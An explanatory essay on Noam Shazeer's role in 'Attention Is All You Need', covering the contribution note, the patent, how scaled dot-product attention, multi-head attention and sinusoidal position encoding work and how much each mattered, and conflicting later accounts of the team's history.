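# Noam Shazeer's contributions to "Attention Is All You Need"

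## What was the paper about, and what does it say Shazeer did?

*Attention Is All You Need* is a paper on machine translation by eight people working at Google, first posted online on 12 June 2017. It introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Noam Shazeer, then a researcher in the Google Brain group, is listed second among the authors. In a footnote on the first page, called the contribution note, the authors describe what each of them did and credit Shazeer with three parts of the design. The purpose of those parts is easier to understand by looking at the translation systems the team wanted to replace.

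### Translation systems in early 2017

A neural translation system of that period had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which wrote the translation from those vectors one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a headline beginning "Jet makers feud", which the software split into "J", "et", "makers", "fe" and "ud". Splitting rare words this way lets a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces cover names and terms that no fixed word list would contain.

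Both halves were usually recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence in order, and at each position t it computes a new state from the current token and the previous state, h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}). The best-known kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates control what stays in the state.

In the basic version, the encoder passed the decoder a single fixed-length vector, however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. They kept the recurrent networks but added a step called attention. Their encoder stored one vector h_j for each source position. Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder scored each source position for relevance, turned the scores into positive weights α_ij that sum to one, and took the weighted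 average c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j. Each output word could then draw on a different part of the source. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score on an English-French test from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations (higher is better).

Google's system used the same design on a much larger scale. Wu and colleagues stacked eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, connected the two with attention, and needed around six days on 96 GPUs to train a basic English-French model. GPUs are chips that do many arithmetic operations at once, and recurrence suits them badly because the state at word 20 can't be computed until the state at word 19 is known. Engineers can use more of each chip's capacity by processing many sentences at once, but memory limits how many fit, and fewer fit when the sentences are long.

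Wu and colleagues recovered some of the speed by putting each layer on its own GPU and letting a layer start before the one below had finished. This meant that only the lowest encoder layer could read the sentence in both directions, because any layer above a two-way layer must wait for both passes to end.

Recurrent networks also had difficulty linking words far apart in a sentence. Uszkoreit, one of the paper's eight authors, illustrated this in *Transformer* (2017), a post on Google's research blog, with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network must step through every word between "bank" and "river" to link them, and the more steps a link takes, the harder it is to learn.

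### What the team proposed, and how well it translated

Shazeer and his seven co-authors removed recurrence altogether and used attention to relate words to each other. Their network relies mainly on self-attention, which is attention among positions in the same sequence. To compute a new vector for "bank", the network compares that word with every word in the sentence, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses them to average the words' vectors. A small feed-forward network then processes the result. The encoder processes all positions at the same time and repeats these steps over six layers. The six-layer decoder works similarly but also attends to the encoder's output.

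During training, the correct translation is already known, so the decoder can also process all its positions at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from each position. When translating a new sentence, the model still generates one token at a time.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues presented *Attention Is All You Need* at the NIPS conference in Long Beach later that year. The paper describes the advantage of self-attention over recurrence in terms of sequence length n and vector size d. The number of consecutive steps grows with n in a recurrent layer but stays constant in a self-attention layer. The total computation per layer is of order n²·d for self-attention and n·d² for recurrence, so self-attention needs less computation when a sentence has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries. That was nearly always true in translation, where the standard model used vectors of 512 numbers.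 For very long texts, recurrence needs less computation.

They tested two sizes of Transformer on a standard set of news sentences, after training on about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English-German and 36 million for English-French. The base model trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, and the big model for 3.5 days. They compared the Transformer with other systems, including ConvS2S, which replaced recurrence with convolutions (filters that slide over neighbouring words), and a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) had published the mixture-of-experts system that January in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*.

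| System | BLEU, English-German | BLEU, English-French | Operations, English-German | Operations, English-French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system (2016) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts (January 2017) | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Best earlier ensemble (several ConvS2S models) | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
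| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English-German, even the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles. It scored 1.3 BLEU points higher than Shazeer's mixture-of-experts model with roughly a sixth of the estimated training compute. The big model scored 2.4 points higher than the mixture-of-experts model with slightly more compute. On English-French, the base model scored 38.1, behind the earlier recurrent and convolutional systems. The big model beat them with about a fifth of the compute of the best earlier single system.

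"Attention Is All You Need" estimates the operation counts by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of chip. The counts imply an assumed speed of about 3.6 trillion operations per second for the older chips used to train the mixture of experts. Shazeer and colleagues had measured only 0.7 to 1.6 trillion on the same type of chip with their mixture-of-experts language models. The counts therefore reflect how much hardware was used, and for how long, more closely than how much arithmetic it did, and the factor of six is rough.

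*Attention Is All You Need* also gives inconsistent scores for English-French. The latest revision, from August 2023, has 41.8 in the results table but 41.0 in section 6.1. The conference version has 41.0 throughout. The abstract in the conference's online record has 27.5 for English-German and 41.1 for English-French, presumably left over from an earlier draft. Only 41.8 beats the best earlier ensemble, but both 41.8 and 41.0 beat every earlier single model.

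A higher BLEU score may not mean a better translation. Wu and colleagues had found that an extra round of training raised their English-French BLEU score by about a point, but human raters saw no matching improvement. "Attention Is All You Need" reports BLEU scores but no human ratings, so a lead of half a point would mean little, though the two-point lead on English-German is harder to dismiss.

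### The contribution note

The note begins, "Equal contribution. Listing order is random." In machine learning the first author is normally the person who did most of the work, but here the order doesn't show how much Ashish Vaswani, who is listed first, or Shazeer, who is listed after him, contributed. The eight authors agreed to call their contributions equal without measuring them, and the rest of the note describes very different kinds of work.

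According to the note, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. He had been fourth author on *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016), which used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Its basic model matched the best earlier accuracy, 86.3%, with 382,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) where the earlier model had 3.4 million, and it could process all the words in parallel. That task only involves choosing one of three labels, while a translation system has to produce whole sentences.

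According to the note, Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformer models, and Vaswani was crucially involved in every aspect of the work. Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention (a way of scoring how well two positions match), multi-head attention (several attention operations side by side) and "the parameter-free position representation" (a fixed signal that marks each token's place). He also "became the other person involved in nearly every detail".

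Niki Parmar designed, built, tuned and evaluated many model variants. Llion Jones tried out further variants and was responsible for the team's initial code, efficient inference (running the trained model) and the visualizations. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent long days on tensor2tensor, the software library that replaced the initial code. According to the note, it greatly improved the results and sped up the research.

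The phrase "the other person" makes sense only alongside the sentence about Vaswani. The note describes only Vaswani and Shazeer as involved across the whole project, which is arguably a larger claim about Shazeer than the credit for the three named ideas. The word "became" suggests that his role grew as the work went on, but the note contains no dates.

"Proposed" identifies the person who put an idea forward within the team. It doesn't establish who wrote the code, who ran the experiments or how far others reshaped the idea, and elsewhere in the note the authors use separate verbs ("designed", "implemented", "tuned") for that sort of work. It also doesn't mean that the idea was new to the field. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in the same paper that dot-product attention was already one of the two most common kinds and that theirs differed only in the scaling factor. Parikh and colleagues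 had computed their attention scores from dot products a year earlier.

The note is fairly good evidence. All eight authors put their names to it at the time, and each had a reason to object if a colleague received credit for someone else's idea. The wording is the same in the conference version and the 2023 revision. But it is a summary of under 150 words, and the people it describes wrote it.

### What Shazeer had worked on before

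By 2017 Shazeer had spent some time on making language models larger. He and four coauthors studied large LSTM models in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz et al., 2016). On a benchmark of about a billion words, they cut the best single-model perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 51.3 to 30.0. In a section headed "Size Matters", they report that their best models were the largest they could fit into a GPU's memory. The best results took three weeks of training on 32 GPUs.

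The mixture-of-experts paper, with Shazeer as first author, describes a way to increase a model's parameters much faster than its computation. For each token, a small gating network picks a few experts and the rest stay idle. Shazeer and colleagues built language models with up to 137 billion parameters in the expert layer, although quality peaked at about 68 billion. Their stated goal was a trillion-parameter model. For translation, they took Google's recurrent system, cut its LSTM layers to three in the encoder and two in the decoder, and inserted expert layers that brought the total to 8.7 billion parameters, compared with 278 million in the original.

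These models still had recurrent layers, and Shazeer and his co-authors had already found that recurrence limited where they could use experts efficiently. Their expert layer was efficient because it could process all the positions of a text in one large batch once the layer below had finished. They suspected that putting experts inside the recurrent step would give more powerful models, but each step would then have to wait for the previous one, so they would lose the large batch. Five months later, in the introduction to the Transformer paper, Shazeer and his new co-authors cited this work as improving efficiency without removing the basic constraint of sequential computation.

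### The patent

Google also patented the design. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), a US patent granted in July 2020, describes an encoder and a decoder built on attention. Its earliest application dates from 23 May 2017, about three weeks before the paper appeared. The patent lists the same eight people as the paper, with Shazeer first and Vaswani last. A related Canadian patent (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) lists them in the same order.

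An inventor list is a formal statement that each person on it helped to conceive something in the patent's claims. It supports the view that the Transformer was joint work and that Shazeer was one of its inventors. It cannot show how much each person did, because US law lets people apply as joint inventors even when their contributions differ in kind and amount, and an inventor need not have contributed to every claim. The patent has no breakdown by person, and the order of names has no legal weight. The order also does not follow the credit in the contribution note. The patent's abstract centres on self-attention in the encoder, and the note credits Uszkoreit, who is fourth on the list, with proposing to use self-attention.

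## How do the three ideas credited to him work, and how much did each matter?

The Transformer uses Shazeer's three ideas at different points. The network adds the position encoding to each token's vector once, before the first layer. Every attention layer then uses multi-head attention, in which each head computes scaled dot-product attention. *Attention Is All You Need* reports ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to see how much it mattered, for the heads and the position encoding. It reports none for the scaling.

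### Scaled dot-product attention

The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query (what the position looks for), a key (what other positions match it on) and a value (what it passes on). It then updates a position in four steps:

1. Take the dot product of the position's query with every key, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This gives one score per key.
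2. Divide each score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key.
3. Apply the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are positive weights that sum to one.
4. Average the values using those weights.

With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V.

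The divisor is there because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors. Suppose the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two entries also has mean 0 and variance 1, and the sum of d_k such products has variance d_k. In the base Transformer d_k is 64, so the scores would have a standard deviation of 8.

If a position has only two keys to choose from, scoring 8 and −8, the softmax gives the first a weight of 0.9999999 and the second about 0.0000001. Training adjusts the scores based on how small changes to them affect the output, but here a small change has almost no effect because the derivative of a weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), or about one ten-millionth. Dividing by √64 = 8 turns the scores into 1 and −1. The weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the derivative rises to about 0.1.

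The divisor changes where training starts and how large the early gradients are, but not what the network can compute. A network without it could reach the same scores by learning query weights one-eighth the size.

Dot-product attention in translation dates back at least to 2015. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning scored decoder states against source states in three ways: with a plain dot product, with a learned matrix between the two vectors, and with a small network like the one Bahdanau and colleagues had used. The second is close to the Transformer's method, because separate query and key matrices also amount to one matrix between the original vectors. Luong and colleagues did not divide the scores, although their LSTM layers had 1,000 cells. They may not have needed to, because LSTM outputs lie between −1 and 1, which keeps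 the scores smaller than the variance argument assumes.

As evidence of a problem with long vectors, Shazeer and his co-authors cited *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017), a comparison of several hundred training runs of recurrent translation models. It tested unscaled dot products against additive attention, the small-network method, at four vector sizes:

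| Vector size | Dot product, BLEU | Additive, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.03 | 22.23 |
| 256 | 22.33 | 22.33 |
| 512 | 21.78 | 22.47 |
| 1,024 | 18.22 | 22.10 |

Britz and colleagues ran each version four times, and the dot-product runs at 1,024 had a standard deviation of only 0.03, so chance doesn't explain the drop. But they didn't investigate it, and wrote that vector size had little effect. The Transformer team proposed the softmax explanation, introducing it with "We suspect". The heads in the base Transformer use vectors with 64 entries, half the smallest size in the table, and at 128 the two methods were only 0.2 points apart. The divisor may have mattered more in a deep network without recurrence, but the 2017 results don't show whether it did. The dot product's main advantage over additive attention was speed, since GPUs have very fast code for multiplying matrices.

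Later researchers found that the divisor doesn't keep scores under control throughout training. The variance argument applies to random vectors, which trained queries and keys are not. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, report that query and key weights tend to grow large unless something prevents it. *QUEST* (2026) describes a feedback loop behind this growth. A token with a long key draws more attention and so has more influence on the next update, which can lengthen the related queries. Eventually the softmax saturates despite the divisor.

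A common remedy is query-key normalisation, from *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020). The network rescales every query and key to a fixed length before taking dot products, then multiplies the scores by a learned number. In the form most often used now, a vector of 64 entries is rescaled to a length of 8, so the dot product of two such vectors can't exceed 64. Dividing by 8 then limits the score to 8, unless the learned scales raise it.

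According to *SwiftQK* (2026), recent series of open language models normalise queries and keys and then apply ordinary scaled dot-product attention. *FLARE++* (2026), an attention design, also keeps the divisor alongside normalised vectors, while *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small language models, replaces it with a learned gain. Normalisation is awkward in models that save memory by never computing full keys when they generate text. Anson and Aitchison instead adjust the learning rates of the query and key weights, and *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) presents a way to normalise without storing the full keys. The divisor is still standard, but many designers now rely on other methods to keep the scores stable.

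### Multi-head attention

A single attention operation gives each position one set of weights and therefore one average. If a word needs information from two places for different reasons, the average blends them. Multi-head attention runs several smaller operations, or heads, side by side, each with its own learned matrices:

H_i = Attention(QW_i^Q, KW_i^K, VW_i^V) for each head i, and output = [H_1, …, H_h]W^O.

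Here Q, K and V are the inputs to the layer, before any head projects them. The square brackets mean that the heads' outputs are joined end to end, and the matrix W^O then mixes them. The base Transformer has h = 8 heads, and each projects vectors of 512 numbers down to 64 numbers.

Using eight heads instead of one full-width head adds no parameters. Each of the eight heads has three matrices of 512 × 64, so together they have 8 × 3 × 512 × 64 = 786,432 parameters. One full-width head would have three matrices of 512 × 512, also 786,432 parameters in total. W^O adds 262,144 in both cases. Computing the scores also takes about the same amount of work, since eight dot products of length 64 need as many multiplications as one of length 512.

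*A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding*, a 2017 paper by Zhouhan Lin and colleagues that the Transformer team cited, had already represented a sentence by several averages of the same text, each with its own weights. It did this once, on top of an LSTM. Shazeer's version gives each head its own queries, keys and values, and the Transformer repeats it in every layer.

To measure the effect, the team varied the number of heads and adjusted the size of each head to keep computation constant. They tested on English-German development data, so these scores aren't comparable with the headline results.

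| Heads | Entries per head | BLEU | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24.9 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 128 | 25.5 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.8 | 4.92 |
| 16 | 32 | 25.8 | 4.91 |
| 32 | 16 | 25.4 | 5.01 |

Using eight attention heads instead of one raised the BLEU score by 0.9. In the same set of experiments, removing dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) lowered the score by 1.2, and cutting the network from six layers to two lowered it by 2.1. So multiple heads gave a real but moderate improvement, and a single-head Transformer still worked. "Attention Is All You Need" doesn't report how much scores varied over repeated runs. In Britz and colleagues' attention experiments the standard deviation reached 0.28, which suggests that the 0.9 gain is fairly reliable and that the differences among 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads are much less reliable.

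The drop at 32 heads may come from the heads being smaller. When the team kept eight heads and shrank only the queries and keys to 16 entries, BLEU fell to 25.1. They thought this suggested that judging how well two positions match is hard, and that a more sophisticated function than a dot product might work better. That model also had 58 million parameters instead of 65 million, which could account for some of the loss.

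Two groups later removed heads from trained models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-Russian translation model and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Closing 38 of the gates lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. Many of the heads that lasted longest had recognisable functions. Some put most of their weight on the neighbouring word, and others linked a verb to its subject or object. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

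Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched heads off without further training. Of the 96 encoder heads in a big English-French Transformer, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and removing four of those improved the translations. Most layers needed only one head, but some needed more, especially the last layer of attention from the decoder to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. Across the whole model, Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads before quality dropped noticeably. That is a much smaller share than the 38 out of 48 that Voita and colleagues removed, but they pruned only the encoder and let the remaining heads adapt.

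A head that is redundant after training may still have been useful during it. Voita and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a model trained from scratch with few heads scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU lower than one pruned down to the same number. Michel and colleagues found that in a smaller model, most heads mattered about equally in the first passes through the data, and some became unimportant only later. Starting with many heads seems to give training more candidates to work with, though neither study tested that explanation directly.

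Models still use multiple heads. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) describes modern language models in which each layer joins its heads' outputs and passes them through an output matrix, as in 2017. The main change is that several query heads now often share one set of keys and values. This saves memory and derives from a proposal Shazeer made after the 2017 paper.

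### Sinusoidal position encoding

Self-attention does not account for word order on its own. Without position information, an encoder would compute the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", because it compares the same three words in each. Recurrent networks don't need added position information because they process words in sequence. ConvS2S, the convolutional translation system, had added a learned vector for each position, and the Transformer team could have done the same.

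Shazeer's version uses fixed values instead, which is why the contribution note calls it parameter-free. For the token at position pos, the entries of the encoding come in pairs:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos/10000^(2i/d)) and PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos/10000^(2i/d)),

where d is the vector size, 512 in the base model, and i runs from 0 to 255. The first pair repeats about every 6.3 tokens. Later pairs change more slowly, and the slowest would take about 60,600 tokens to repeat. It's a little like a clock with 256 hands, whose combined positions identify the time.

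The attraction of sines and cosines is that moving along the text by k tokens has the same effect wherever one starts. Write ω for the speed of one pair, so that its entries at position p are sin(ωp) and cos(ωp). The standard addition formulas give

sin(ω(p + k)) = cos(ωk)·sin(ωp) + sin(ωk)·cos(ωp)

cos(ω(p + k)) = −sin(ωk)·sin(ωp) + cos(ωk)·cos(ωp).

The multipliers depend on k but not on p, and they rotate the pair by the angle ωk. With ω = 1, the pair at position 3 is (0.14, −0.99), and rotating it by two radians gives (−0.96, 0.28), the pair at position 5. The same rotation turns the pair at position 103 into the pair at position 105. Shazeer and his co-authors hypothesised that this would make it easy for the network to learn rules such as "look two words back".

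The ablation showed no clear benefit from sinusoids. The model scored 25.8 BLEU with them and 25.7 with learned position vectors, and perplexity was 4.92 for both. The team chose sinusoids because they might work on sequences longer than any in training, whereas a learned table has no entries for the extra positions. The team published no test of this. When Ofir Press and colleagues tested it on language models in 2021, performance with sinusoids got worse soon after the text passed the training length.

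The original encoding has largely disappeared from large language models, but its rotation survives in rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. Instead of adding anything to the token vectors, the network rotates pairs of entries in each attention layer's queries and keys by angles proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n then depends on the positions only through the distance m − n. With Shazeer's encoding, the network had to learn how to use relative distance, whereas the rotary method builds it into the score. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in 2025, use the rotary method.

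Some language models omit the position signal from part of the network. A decoder's mask lets the first token attend only to itself, and the tenth to itself and the nine before it, so the network can pick up order indirectly. Adi Haviv and colleagues found in 2022 that language models with no explicit positions stayed competitive with ordinary ones. Meta's Llama 4, from 2025, uses rotary encoding in most layers and no position encoding in the rest. Of the three ideas, position encoding mattered least in its original form.

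### Schmidhuber's claim to have been first

Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-inventor of the LSTM, argues that the core of the Transformer dates from 1991, a claim he restated in a June 2026 essay, "Munich 1991". He bases it on a March 1991 technical report on what he now calls fast weight programmers, in which one network learns to set the weights of another as it processes a sequence.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, set out the connection. If one removes the softmax from attention, the output at position i is the sum of the earlier values v_j, each multiplied by the dot product of its key k_j with the query q_i. That sum can be regrouped:

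Σ_j v_j(k_j · q_i) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ)q_i = W_i q_i, where W_i = W_{i−1} + v_i k_iᵀ.

So the network can keep one matrix W, add the product of a value and a key to it at each step, and read from it by multiplying it by the query. The 1991 system updated its fast weights in the same way. The algebra is correct and applies to "linear" Transformers, a later family that replaces the softmax with a function that allows this regrouping.

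The softmax in the 2017 Transformer prevents the regrouping. A fast weight matrix stays the same size however long the text gets, and Schlag and colleagues point out that some associations interfere once it holds more of them than its keys have dimensions. The ordinary Transformer keeps every key and value, so it avoids that limit but needs memory that grows with the text. It is fair to call the 1991 system an early form of linear attention, but calling it the first Transformer treats the softmax as a detail, which is hard to defend when the two designs store information so differently.

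Replies to Schmidhuber have mostly accepted the mathematics but disputed how much credit follows from it. In *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter article written with some help from AI, akmaier agrees that the mechanism of linear Transformers was present in the early 1990s and that later authors should cite it. But akmaier credits the 2017 team with finding a combination that worked on real text, and lists scaled dot-product attention, multiple heads and position information as its first ingredients. Turing Post, another newsletter, examined Schmidhuber's wider claim to have had attention first and concluded that he had a similar idea much earlier but "didn't make it work". It found no evidence that he had influenced Bahdanau, who described his own group's discovery as independent.

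*Attention Is All You Need* cites Schmidhuber's work on LSTMs but not his 1991 work on fast weights. Readers can reasonably object to this gap in the paper's account of its background, but it takes little credit away from Shazeer, because the 1991 work overlaps with the paper in matching queries to keys by dot products, not in the divisor, the parallel heads or the sinusoids. Shazeer himself has made no great claim to originality. When The Batch's *AI Transformed* asked where he finds new ideas, he answered, "Mostly building on old ideas."

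## How do Shazeer and his co-authors tell the story?

Most of what is known about when Shazeer joined the project, and how far the others had got by then, comes from interviews the authors gave years later. The most detailed account is Steven Levy's *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI*, a profile of the eight that Wired published in March 2024.

### The account in Wired

Levy starts with Uszkoreit, who already thought self-attention could replace recurrent networks. In 2016 Uszkoreit had lunch with Polosukhin, who was working on a system to answer questions directly on Google's search page. Such a system has only milliseconds to respond, and Polosukhin was struggling to build one that worked well enough with little computation. Uszkoreit suggested self-attention. Vaswani joined them, and the three wrote a design document called "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for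 Various Tasks". So the project already had its name and basic mechanism when Shazeer arrived.

Parmar and Jones joined next. Kaiser and his intern, Gomez, had a related project and decided to merge it with the group's. Polosukhin left Google in early 2017 to start a company. The group built a self-attention model for translation, and Uszkoreit told Levy that it did about as well as LSTM systems, but "it wasn't better".

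Shazeer told Levy that he heard about the project by accident, when he was walking past Kaiser's desk and heard Vaswani talking about self-attention and Parmar sounding excited about it. He already found recurrent networks irritating and wanted to help replace them. He wrote his own version of the team's code. "I took the basic idea and made the thing up myself," he said. He occasionally asked Kaiser a question, but mostly worked alone until he had something to show the others. Levy dates this to 2017 without naming a month, so Shazeer had at most four and a half months before the conference deadline on 19 May.

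According to Gomez, Shazeer's results set off a sprint. The team trained the paper's two sizes of model and kept removing or swapping components to see which ones helped. Gomez described the finished design as the product of very fast trial and error. In one case the model behaved oddly because they hadn't done the masking properly. Parmar recalled that the last English-French score arrived about five minutes before they submitted the paper, which may be why that score differs between versions of the paper.

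Shazeer also told Levy that he was surprised to see his name first in an early draft. The team later dropped any ranking and added the line about equal contribution and random order. Google's first patent application, filed four days after the deadline, also lists Shazeer first, so its order may come from the draft. His place in the draft suggests that whoever typed the list valued his contribution highly, but this is weak evidence because Levy doesn't explain who chose the order or why.

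Levy himself calls Shazeer's arrival critical and cites Uszkoreit, who said ideas like self-attention need very careful implementation, often by a few experienced "magicians", before they show any signs of life. Uszkoreit was speaking generally, and "magicians" could include others on the team. Jones referred to Shazeer directly, saying "Noam is a wizard" when talking about the ablations, which Shazeer's code had made easier and which left the team with a much simpler model.

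Uszkoreit and Jones both had some reason to tell the story differently. Uszkoreit was admitting that the model built on his idea had stalled. Jones, who had been responsible for the team's initial code, was praising a colleague who had redone work that was partly Jones's own. Their accounts are therefore more convincing than praise from someone with nothing to lose by it, even though they gave them nearly seven years later.

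### Where the accounts differ

Shazeer gave The Batch an interview in 2020 or 2021, when he still worked at Google. He said he had heard a few colleagues in the hallway proposing to replace LSTMs with attention, and had answered, "Heck yeah!" He didn't name the colleagues or mention rewriting any code, although he had been asked how the idea of self-attention evolved.

Madhumita Murgia told a fuller version in the Financial Times in July 2023, which also has a hallway scene but with different people in it. Gilbert and Rosenthal (2025) retold the story in *Google*, an episode of their business-history podcast Acquired, and acknowledged that they drew on Levy.

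| Account | Whom Shazeer overheard | The model before he joined |
|---|---|---|
| The Batch | "A few of my colleagues", in the hallway | Not described |
| Murgia, Financial Times | Uszkoreit and Vaswani, in a hallway | Early prototypes worked |
| Levy, Wired | Vaswani and Parmar, near Kaiser's desk | As good as LSTM systems, but no better |
| Gilbert and Rosenthal | Not described | Working, but no better than LSTMs |

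Who was in the corridor matters little. Both versions that give names include Vaswani, and there may have been more than one conversation. People often misremember such details, and The Batch interview, the earliest of the four accounts, doesn't resolve the question.

The more important difference is how well the model was working when Shazeer joined. Murgia describes him joining a project that was already going well, while Levy describes him getting a stalled one moving. Both can be true if "worked" means that the prototypes produced decent translations. Researchers had been improving LSTMs for years, so a new design that matched them was already a success of a kind. But it gave Google no strong reason to switch, and a paper reporting a tie would have attracted much less attention.

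The accounts also disagree about when Shazeer joined. Murgia describes three people with prototypes and a chance conversation that turned their experiments into a proper collaboration. In Levy's version, Shazeer was the last of the eight to join. The contribution note fits Levy's version better, since its word "became" implies that Shazeer wasn't central from the start.

A columnist in The Japan Times (2023) told a different origin story, which doesn't mention the hallway. In this version, researchers discussed over lunch in 2017 how computers could generate text more efficiently, then ran experiments for five months. Levy also describes a lunch, but his took place in 2016, between two people, and was about answering search questions. The columnist probably combined that lunch with the work of early 2017. In a podcast interview, Jones also described the project's beginnings as "a bunch of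 people talking over lunch", according to automatic captions quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Llion Jones*. His description is too vague to decide between the two dates, but it suggests that the work began informally and that no manager assigned it.

In March 2024 seven of the eight authors, all but Parmar, appeared on a panel hosted by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA. Jones said that in the ablations the team had started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and "to our surprise it started ...". He said the paper's title came from this, since attention was the part they couldn't do without.

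This seems to conflict with the paper, where removing components mostly made translations worse. Jones was presumably describing an earlier stage, before the published ablations, when the team was still throwing out parts that didn't help. If so, some of the improvement came from removing parts, and it would be hard to credit that to any one person.

In NVIDIA's write-up, Shazeer's contribution to the panel was to compare recurrent networks to the steam engine, which could have powered an industrial revolution but "it would just have been a pain", and Transformers to internal combustion. He claimed no credit for himself. Gomez said the ambition to handle every type of data had been there "on day zero". Gomez joined later than that, but the words "Various Tasks" in the title of the design document support his account.

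Jones discussed the subject again on 19 May 2026 in a conference talk, AI Week's *Transformer Anecdotes* (2026). In the captions that Buteau quotes, Jones says "we literally designed the transformer to work as fast as possible" on the hardware of the time. Shazeer makes much the same point about hardware in his interviews, but Jones describes designing for speed as an aim of the whole group.

### Did his version of the code make the model work?

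Gilbert and Rosenthal make the boldest claim. They write that Shazeer "rewrites the entire codebase from scratch" and that the Transformer then crushes Google Translate's LSTM system. Levy more modestly writes that Shazeer wrote his own version of the code and took the system to a new level before the sprint.

The obvious test would be to train the team's earlier model and Shazeer's version on the same data for the same time, then compare their scores. *Attention Is All You Need* contains no such comparison, and neither Levy nor the podcast gives any scores.

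The published ablations give a rough estimate of how much his three named ideas contributed. Only multiple heads showed a clear gain, 0.9 BLEU. The finished base model beat Google's recurrent system by 2.7 BLEU on English-German. If the early model was about level with that system, multiple heads would explain about a third of that 2.7-point lead. The estimate is shaky because the two figures were measured on different test sentences and Uszkoreit didn't say which LSTM system he meant. The early model may also have had several heads already.

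Much of the remaining gain probably came from ordinary engineering, such as choosing layer sizes, setting the learning rate and fixing bugs. In the team's tests, dropout alone mattered more than the extra heads. Shazeer's code may well have contained many such improvements. Levy writes that colleagues later used words like "alchemy" and "bells and whistles" to describe his work, which sounds more like many small adjustments than one decisive idea.

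Written accounts from 2017 credit other people for the code. In its contribution note, "Attention Is All You Need" credits Kaiser and Gomez's library, tensor2tensor, with much better results and does not mention a rewrite by Shazeer. In his blog post that August, Uszkoreit wrote that the library was speeding up the team's experiments "immensely", and he listed all eight authors as having carried out the research, without saying who did what. Both accounts were written within months of the events, which is a good reason to prefer them where they conflict with later interviews.

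The 2017 and 2024 accounts may not conflict, though. The team replaced Jones's initial code with tensor2tensor, and Shazeer wrote his own version of the team's code while asking questions of Kaiser, who was building tensor2tensor. Shazeer could have written his Transformer inside the new library, or written it separately and moved it there. Either way, the authors could be right both in crediting the library with the better results in 2017 and in recalling Shazeer's work on the model in 2024. *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation* (Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) describes the library as including the "reference implementation" of the Transformer, meaning the version others should treat as standard. Shazeer is one of the paper's 13 authors, along with everyone else from the 2017 paper except Polosukhin. This is consistent with his code having ended up in the library, but it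 doesn't show which lines he wrote.

The public code history of tensor2tensor doesn't settle the question either. Google released the library in June 2017, after the team had submitted the paper, so the public record starts with a Transformer that already worked. Google has not released the versions from that spring, which could show when scores rose and whose changes raised them.

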